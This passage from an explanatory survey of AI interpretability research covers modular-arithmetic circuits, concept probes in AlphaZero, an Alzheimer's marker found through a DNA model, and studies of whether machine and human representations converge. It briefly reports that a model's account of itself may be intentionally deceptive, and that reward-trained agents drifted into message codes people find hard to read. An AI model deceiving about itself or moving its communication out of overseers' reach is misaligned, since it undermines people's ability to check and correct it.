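With 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the one next to it 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles at once, on which one hour is a turn of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 3.2°. For the sum 100 + 50, the right answer is 37. The wrong answer 45 is eight hours away, and it scores 0.998 on the first circle because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of the 113 steps in a full turn. On the second circle it scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

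Nanda and colleagues found the circles by noticing that the network's internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that only a few frequencies mattered. They then looked for the identities and found that one combination of the network's numbers was close to 44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B, where A and B are the angles of the two inputs on the first circle. The two coefficients are nearly equal, as the first identity requires.

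They also tested the explanation by changing the network. When they replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, its error rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. When they kept only the waves at the five frequencies in its output, its error fell by 70%, probably because much of the rest was noise. Removing the combinations that carry the sines and cosines made the network perform worse than random guessing.

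### Other explanations of the same arithmetic

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a second method, found in similar networks trained on a clock with 59 hours. It calls Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other. A network can do this with attention, a mechanism that adjusts how much each input influences the result. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant, the network instead used the point halfway between the two inputs.

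On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), in the direction of 15°. The point halfway between 12 and 1 lies in the same direction, and the point halfway between 4 and 9 lies on the same line but on the other side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 1 on the clock has its midpoint on this line, and every other answer has its own line. The network can therefore get the answer from the line.

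The Pizza method fails when the two hours are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 add up to 8, 10 and 12, but their midpoints are all at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the sums. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause errors too, so the network combines several circles. One such network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues let it use just one circle, and 91.4% with three.

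The two methods predict different outputs, because only the Pizza method should give less confident answers when the inputs are far apart on the circle. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict measure, only 34% of one-layer networks and 6% of four-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the remaining networks for later work.

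Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza were different methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argued that all these networks follow one general strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every set. In much the same way, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10, although the network's sets have blurred edges.

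In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both networks, the numbers going into the first layer of neurons formed the same disc of midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and McCracken's team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

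If they are right, the circles and frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found are real, but Nanda and colleagues were wrong about how the network combines the two inputs. Their explanation had passed unusually strict tests on a tiny network, so explanations of much larger networks deserve more caution, although further inspection did expose the mistake.

Modular multiplication, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, is a more encouraging example. Networks can learn it, but researchers could not find a simple method inside them because every frequency in their Fourier analysis seemed to matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the problem was their choice of Fourier transform, which suits addition. Only a few frequencies stand out with the version that suits multiplication.

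The network turns multiplication into addition. For example, the first six powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7. The remainders 2 and 6 come from 3² and 3³, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, whose remainder is 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 directly gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5.

The multiplication network looked impossible to interpret until someone tried the right mathematics, which already existed. A network that relied on mathematics nobody has invented would look just as messy, and researchers would have no better transform to try.

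### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a harder test, because nobody knows how to play chess as well as it does. McGrath and colleagues probed its network for well over a hundred human concepts. The simplest included whether a player still has both bishops. The most complex was the overall score that Stockfish 8 would give a position. Stockfish 8 is a chess program that judges positions by rules people wrote. For concepts like this score, they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others.

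A probe scores 1 if it predicts a concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. The probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 by the tenth layer once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the board itself, so the network had computed something useful for predicting them. The probes could hardly predict a few concepts, including the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop.

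The probes' mistakes also revealed a real difference between Stockfish and AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues looked at the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In 12 of these positions the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore such a capture because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's network has to take more account of it.

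These results are good evidence that a machine can arrive at many human concepts without studying human games, but they do not prove that AlphaZero uses these concepts when it chooses a move. A probe for "can capture the queen" might instead detect something that usually goes along with it. Chess concepts are also hard to test separately, because changing one often changes others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

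### What a search for known concepts misses

McGrath and colleagues had to define each concept as a formula applied to the board before they could probe AlphaZero for it. Probing can therefore detect only concepts that people already know. Pierucci and colleagues think researchers mostly find human concepts in networks because those are the concepts they look for.

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model uses but that has no adequate human counterpart. They argue that many such distinctions are possible, because a network with N possible internal states has 2^N ways of sorting those states into two groups. With only 300 states, there would be more ways than atoms in the observable universe, and people could describe hardly any of them briefly.

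This shows very little about real networks, since almost all of these groupings are arbitrary and would be useless to any network. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only the distinctions a model uses matter, and that experiments are needed to find out whether any of these are beyond human concepts.

They propose that researchers first locate a pattern and then ask what it means. A good candidate would appear reliably in many contexts and change the model's behaviour when researchers altered it, but people could not agree on a label for it. Schut and colleagues' search worked partly like this, since it started from AlphaZero's choices rather than a list of human ideas.

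Failing to interpret a pattern is weak evidence that it represents something people cannot understand. The autoencoder may have produced a meaningless mixture, or researchers may be using the wrong tool, as they did with multiplication.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

The argument from inspection would be strongest if researchers found something new inside a network and then confirmed it without the network. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports an early example. It studied Pleiades, which the company Prima Mente built to model DNA and its chemical markings. Pleiades can help detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood.

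Examining the model led Goodfire to hypothesize that the lengths of the fragments carry information about Alzheimer's. It then trained a separate, much simpler model on fragment lengths alone. That model scored 0.78, which means that, given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, it would rank the person with Alzheimer's as more likely to have the disease 78% of the time. Chance would be 50%.

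According to the trade publication GEN, the fragments reflect how the DNA was packed inside the cell and how the cell died. Researchers already used fragment patterns to look for cancer, so the connection with Alzheimer's is the new part. This finding goes further than the studies of protein-folding networks, which mostly recovered chemistry biologists already knew.

The simpler model is a useful check on the finding, because people can understand fragment length and measure it without Pleiades. But the company that made the discovery ran this pilot study. A score of 0.78 is too low for a diagnosis, and fragment lengths might differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as how laboratories handled the blood. Other researchers would need to find the same pattern in new patients to confirm it.

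### Explaining the network and explaining the world

Even if the fragment lengths are a real sign of Alzheimer's, Goodfire has explained what Pleiades relies on, but not why the disease would change the lengths. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticize how often people confuse these two kinds of explanation. They prefer having experts test a model's predictions to trying to explain the model afterward.

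How much an explanation of a network also explains its subject depends on the case. Anyone who understands the addition network also knows a way to add on a clock. In medicine, a correct account of the network might reveal only that it had learned to recognise the hospital where each sample came from. Doctors would want to know this, even though it would explain nothing about the disease.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that simplified explanations of a complex network are either unfaithful, meaning they misdescribe what the network computes, or of unknown faithfulness. They say a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would be the original network itself. That standard seems too demanding, because an explanation can leave out details and still be right about the main ones. Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the network, as Nanda and colleagues did.

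But it is easy to find an explanation that fits and is still wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's account to networks trained on permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list, and proposed that these networks multiply matrices, or tables of numbers. A later paper, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), found the same concentrated patterns in the weights but almost no sign of the matrix multiplication. It instead attributed the patterns to how the networks sort permutations into groups.

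A convincing explanation can also make people overestimate what they know. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned in 2024 that scientists who rely on AI may have "illusions of understanding". They may think they understand something better than they do, as the people in Frank Keil's research did with bicycles. They may also believe they have considered every hypothesis when they have considered only those their tools can test. A long list of human concepts found in AlphaZero could create the second illusion if people mistake it for a complete list of what AlphaZero has learned.

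Researchers can guard against mistaken explanations by writing down what they expect to happen before they change a network or give it a new kind of input. If they understand the network, their predictions should usually be right. Nanda's case shows that this test does not catch every mistake, but it is much better than judging an explanation by how clear it seems.

### New words for machine concepts

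Some researchers think interpretability is partly a language problem. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should invent words for machine concepts instead of labelling them with the nearest human ones. In 2017, OpenAI found a single number inside a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues point out that a new name would have reminded people that the machine's concept probably differs from human sentiment.

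Hewitt and colleagues compare this with how chess players say "fork" or "pin" instead of describing the pieces each time. People can combine a useful word with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". The word also leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations but keeps enough to be informative. This is a good reply to the complaint that explanations always leave something out, because a word that left nothing out would be useless. Hewitt and colleagues add that biologists still do not understand a small worm despite having mapped every connection in its nervous system.

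One method adds a new word to a language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and researchers train only the new word's list, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One such word controls the length of an answer, and another makes answers more varied. A third stands for what the model treats as a good answer, so people can ask for answers that are "good" in this sense and study what they have in common.

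A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), trained a word that made Google's model Gemma answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, it gave "lack", which seemed to them barely related to short answers. Yet "lack" does affect Gemma's responses. The paper calls such words "machine-only synonyms".

The example is trivial, but it shows how someone could name a machine's concept and use it reliably without seeing why it fits. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They think new words will help most with concepts just beyond what people already know.

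### Asking the model to teach

A language model might also help people learn its concepts by talking to them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose conversations in which the model works out what a person knows and what confuses them, then adapts its explanations. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can speak. It would notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quieter positions, set puzzles at the right level, and answer questions about a new concept called "super_chess_37".

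A model's description of itself in conversation may be wrong or even intentionally deceptive, a weakness that probes and circuit tracing lack. Kim and colleagues say that inspecting the network directly may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers asking a model to explain itself while they alter its internal numbers. A mismatch between the explanation and the effect of the change would show that something is wrong with the explanation.

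Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that such teaching would be hard to evaluate. No two conversations are the same, and the learner's replies affect what the model says next, so researchers cannot easily compare methods or repeat an experiment. They suggest using language models in place of some of the learners. That would be cheap but risky, since the models that judged explanations in the circuit-fault trial preferred ones that did not help people. Kim and colleagues still want to measure whether people do better at a real task, such as finding faults in a model more quickly.

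## How alike machine and human representations are

According to the argument from likeness, machines and people learn from the same world and often the same texts, so machines' concepts should be similar enough to human ones for people to learn. Researchers can measure this similarity by comparing two systems' representations, without first choosing which concepts to look for.

### Counting shared neighbours

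Researchers can compare how two networks arrange a set of items by checking which items each network represents with similar numbers. They can't compare the networks number by number, because one may represent a picture with 768 numbers and the other with 1,024, and the tenth number need not mean the same thing in both.

Suppose two systems represent six things. System A arranges them by what kind of thing they are, and System B partly by where people usually find them. For each item, we list the two nearest others in each system and count how many appear in both lists:

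| Item | Nearest in System A | Nearest in System B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat, wolf | cat, car | 1/2 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1/2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, tractor | 1/2 |
| Car | van, tractor | van, dog | 1/2 |
| Van | car, tractor | car, tractor | 1 |
| Tractor | van, car | van, car | 1 |

The average is 0.67, but two systems that picked neighbours at random would score 0.4 on average, because each item has only five others to choose from. For k neighbours and n items, the average score by chance is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

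The same method can compare a system that processes pictures with one that processes text. Researchers give the first system a set of pictures and the second their captions, then check whether pictures that are close together in the first system's representation have captions that are close together in the second's.

This score doesn't take distances into account. Two maps can place the same towns next to each other even if one stretches the north of the country to twice its size. Global measures compare the whole arrangement and would detect the difference.

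### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of one world, and the hypothesis is that stronger models represent that world more closely, whether they learn from pictures or sentences.

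Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more visual tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it placed close together matched the pictures that the vision models placed close together. They also confirmed an earlier finding that language models trained only on text place colours at roughly the distances people perceive between them.

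They gave several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world:

1. Suppose snow appears in 10% of scenes and sledges in 2%. If the two were unrelated, both would appear in 0.2% of scenes. In fact, both appear in 1%, five times as often.
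2. A common training method teaches a network to tell things that occur together from things that don't. At its best, the network makes the similarity of two things equal to the logarithm of this ratio plus a constant. For snow and sledges the logarithm is about 1.6.
3. If every event produces exactly one picture and one word, pictures of snow and sledges occur together exactly as often as the words do. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from words therefore end up with the same similarities.

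The third step is unrealistic, because people leave most of what they see out of their captions, and no picture clearly conveys a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept this, and they also point out that the score between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data become alike, but finds no good reason to accept the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events. A distribution is not a representation, so it is unclear what it would mean for representations to converge to it.

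### Natural abstractions

Huh and colleagues mostly compared machines with each other. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis covers people as well. He starts from the fact that most details of a system make no difference to anything far away. In a box of gas, collisions quickly scramble any information about where each molecule was. After that, only a short summary, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, is useful for predicting the gas's effect on something outside the box.

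Wentworth hypothesises that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that these are the concepts people use, and that many other kinds of mind would learn them too. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his work, proves some of the mathematical results behind the hypothesis but criticises the progress made so far.

People who share a world can still have very different concepts. A commenter in *testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro* gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a journey by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, though it could be completely imaginary. The navigators found it extremely hard to see what a map drawn from above represented. The commenter can now explain the navigators' method in two sentences, so the anthropologists'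 difficulty, at least, was temporary.

Wentworth replies in the same discussion that different minds need not use all the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he thinks natural abstractions differ enough from one another that if two minds share one, they will mean the same thing by it, which would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples.

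He also accepts that some summaries are too large for a human brain, such as everything that the DNA sequences of one kind of tree have in common. People can refer to this pattern and learn facts about it without holding it in mind. This helps people use a machine's concept, but they have the concept only in the weak sense that lets someone who can't recognise an elm talk about elms.

### Chance, sample size and meaning

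Two studies in 2026 tested the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis and found it weaker than it had looked.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. On many global measures, even unrelated representations score above zero, and the score rises when networks use more numbers to represent each item. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper networks have many more chances of a lucky match.

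To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and recorded the resulting scores. Suppose 5% of shuffles score above 0.40 and the real pairing scores 0.55. The corrected score is then (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.25.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common global measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the neighbour score. They concluded that the representations of stronger models increasingly match in which items are close to each other, but not in how far apart the items are.

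In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 captioned pictures, and in a collection that small, two systems may share a nearest neighbour simply because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

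Agreement hardly changed when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. In a collection of 15 million, the nearest 1% is 150,000 items, so the models seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100–250 words. Stronger language models tended to be more like vision models, but this trend levelled off for recent models on tests of reasoning and knowledge, and only partly continued on tests of everyday language.

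This is good evidence against full convergence, but it doesn't show that the differences are hard to understand. In one of Koepke and colleagues' illustrations, a vision model matches a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the picture's caption with one about the same make of car. The matches differ, but a person can easily understand both.

A high score doesn't guarantee the same meaning either. Suppose a pattern in a network appears for dogs and also for wolves photographed indoors. It might stand for "dog", in which case its appearance for wolves is an error, or for "dog or indoor wolf", in which case it is correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that measures based on correlation can't distinguish these two cases, and recommends studying how a system uses the pattern in its tasks.

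### Brains and behaviour

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a test of the Platonic hypothesis. If brains share the representation that models are converging on, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains.

At first, this seemed true for vision. In the 2010s, researchers found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures somewhat like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain that helps recognise objects. They measured the match by using the network's numbers to predict the neurons' activity, much as a probe predicts a label. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also matched the neurons better.

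Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend had reversed. On one benchmark, models matched the neurons better as they became more accurate, until they labelled about 70% of test pictures correctly. At that point the best explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity, and more accurate models explained less. The same happened on a second set of recordings from monkeys. EVA-02, a 2023 model that beat people at labelling pictures, matched the neurons no better than a model from 2019.

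Linsley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts the models relied on. A model of middling accuracy matched people best. More accurate models relied more on features such as background textures and watermarks. But when the researchers trained models to use the parts people had marked, the models matched both people and monkey neurons more closely. The growing difference therefore came from how the models were trained, and could be reduced by training them differently.

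Other comparisons are more favourable. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared many vision models with scans of human brains and found that V-JEPA 2, a recent family of models that learns from video, matched best. This suggests that newer models are not necessarily less like brains, at least if they learn from something closer to ordinary seeing. But very different models got nearly equal scores, so a good score is weak evidence that a model works like the brain.

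*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) is more informative because it separates what models share from what is specific to each. It breaks each model's representation of objects into dimensions, which are roughly the separate ways objects can differ, and scores each dimension by how many other models share it. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted the activity of monkey neurons better than the other half did. It also better predicted people's judgements about sets of three objects, though it was right only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

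These results support the argument from likeness for what the models share, and suggest that the parts unique to one model are less humanlike. But all of these studies are about seeing ordinary objects, so they provide little evidence about abstract ideas such as those in a proof.

### A shared world or shared text

The vision models in these studies learned mostly from photographs people chose to take, and the language models learned from text people wrote. Their similarity could therefore come from the world, from human habits, or from both. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to imitate human abilities, which could make models more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

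The source of the likeness matters for discoveries. A language model can pick up a human distinction just because people write about it. For example, Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, so a model must distinguish them to predict Russian text. Likeness that comes from text covers only ideas people have already expressed, while likeness that comes from the world might extend to ideas nobody has had yet.

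AlphaZero is the best test of this, because it learned chess by self-play. McGrath and colleagues still found many human chess concepts in its network, so playing the same game can be enough to produce considerable likeness. Schut and colleagues also found concepts there that were less typical of human play. AlphaZero may be a special case, since Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that do many different tasks. They warn that a specialised system may find shortcuts that help with its task but contain little information about the rest of the world.

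Research on smell gives some evidence from outside games. Pierucci and colleagues describe a network that arranges molecules by how they smell. The same arrangement predicts how the noses and brains of distantly related animals respond, and how the animals behave. The animals did not learn from human writing, so their similarity to the network probably reflects the chemistry that both respond to.

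Training by reward can also reduce the likeness to human representations that a model gained from text. In experiments that Pierucci and colleagues cite, AI agents learned to cooperate on a task by exchanging messages, and researchers rewarded them only for success. Some agents invented codes that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. Others started with human language and drifted away from it unless the researchers added something to keep them close to it. In one study, the code also changed how the agents represented what they saw, leading them to emphasise the distinctions it used.

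Developers also train language models by reward, so something similar could happen to them. The experiments used small agents and simple games, and a code that people find hard to read may still express ordinary ideas. But the experiments show that a system can start out close to human language and then drift away from it.

### Concepts that people may lack

In their September 2026 paper on "xeno-interpretability", Pierucci and colleagues separate weaker ways a system could be alien from a stronger one, in which it makes distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. In the weaker cases, a system might be far more capable than people, or have strange goals that people can still describe. It might also suggest ideas that scientists were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. Artiles and colleagues looked for ideas of this kind in their work on "alien science".

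One example is a single pattern in a network that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. People might call all of these broken expectations, but the model might be grouping them by something more precise that nobody has a word for.

The example is invented, as are the others in the paper. Another example is the midpoint between a model's numbers for love and its numbers for one of Gödel's theorems. That midpoint would matter only if the model used it.

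The closest real cases they cite come from animals. Researchers have found that sperm whale calls combine rhythm and tempo in structured ways, but they mostly don't know what the calls are for. Neural networks have also picked out units of dolphin and bird sounds without human labels. People can therefore map a system of signals before they understand it. However, the whale researchers may lack evidence about what the whales are doing, not a concept that people are unable to form.

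Pierucci and colleagues suggest that researchers might learn a lot about what a pattern does and which other patterns are close to it without knowing what it means. But people learned what electrons are in much the same way, from what electrons do and how they relate to other things. Researchers who could use such facts to predict what a model would do in new situations may have acquired a new concept.

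Cognitive closure means that people could never form a concept, not just that they lack it so far. The paper gives no evidence of such closure for the concepts it describes, and its authors hope that researchers can eventually translate at least some of them.

### Why average likeness does not settle the question

All the likeness scores are averages. Suppose a person and a machine agree completely about the neighbours of 990 items and not at all about those of another ten. Their score is 0.99, but the machine's discovery may depend on those ten. Convergence between machines doesn't rule out such gaps either, because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models could converge on a distinction that people lack.

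A difference between machine and human representations is not necessarily interesting, because much of what is peculiar to one vision model may be noise or an accident of its training. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the model performs worse without the peculiar features, and then whether people can learn them.

Likeness makes such learning easier because a teacher can use familiar ideas to explain an unfamiliar one. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles, for example, already knew most of the ideas in them. Davidson thought people need background agreement to make sense of a partial failure of translation, and the broad categories that models and people share could provide it. But likeness does not guarantee that every remaining difference can be explained.

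Some differences are easy to understand once someone finds them. Nobody could have told from a likeness score that accurate vision models were using watermarks, but anyone can see why a watermark might help a model guess what is in a picture. Linsley and colleagues describe many of the models' other strategies as inscrutable, and think some could be valuable for analysing medical images, a task human vision did not evolve to do well.
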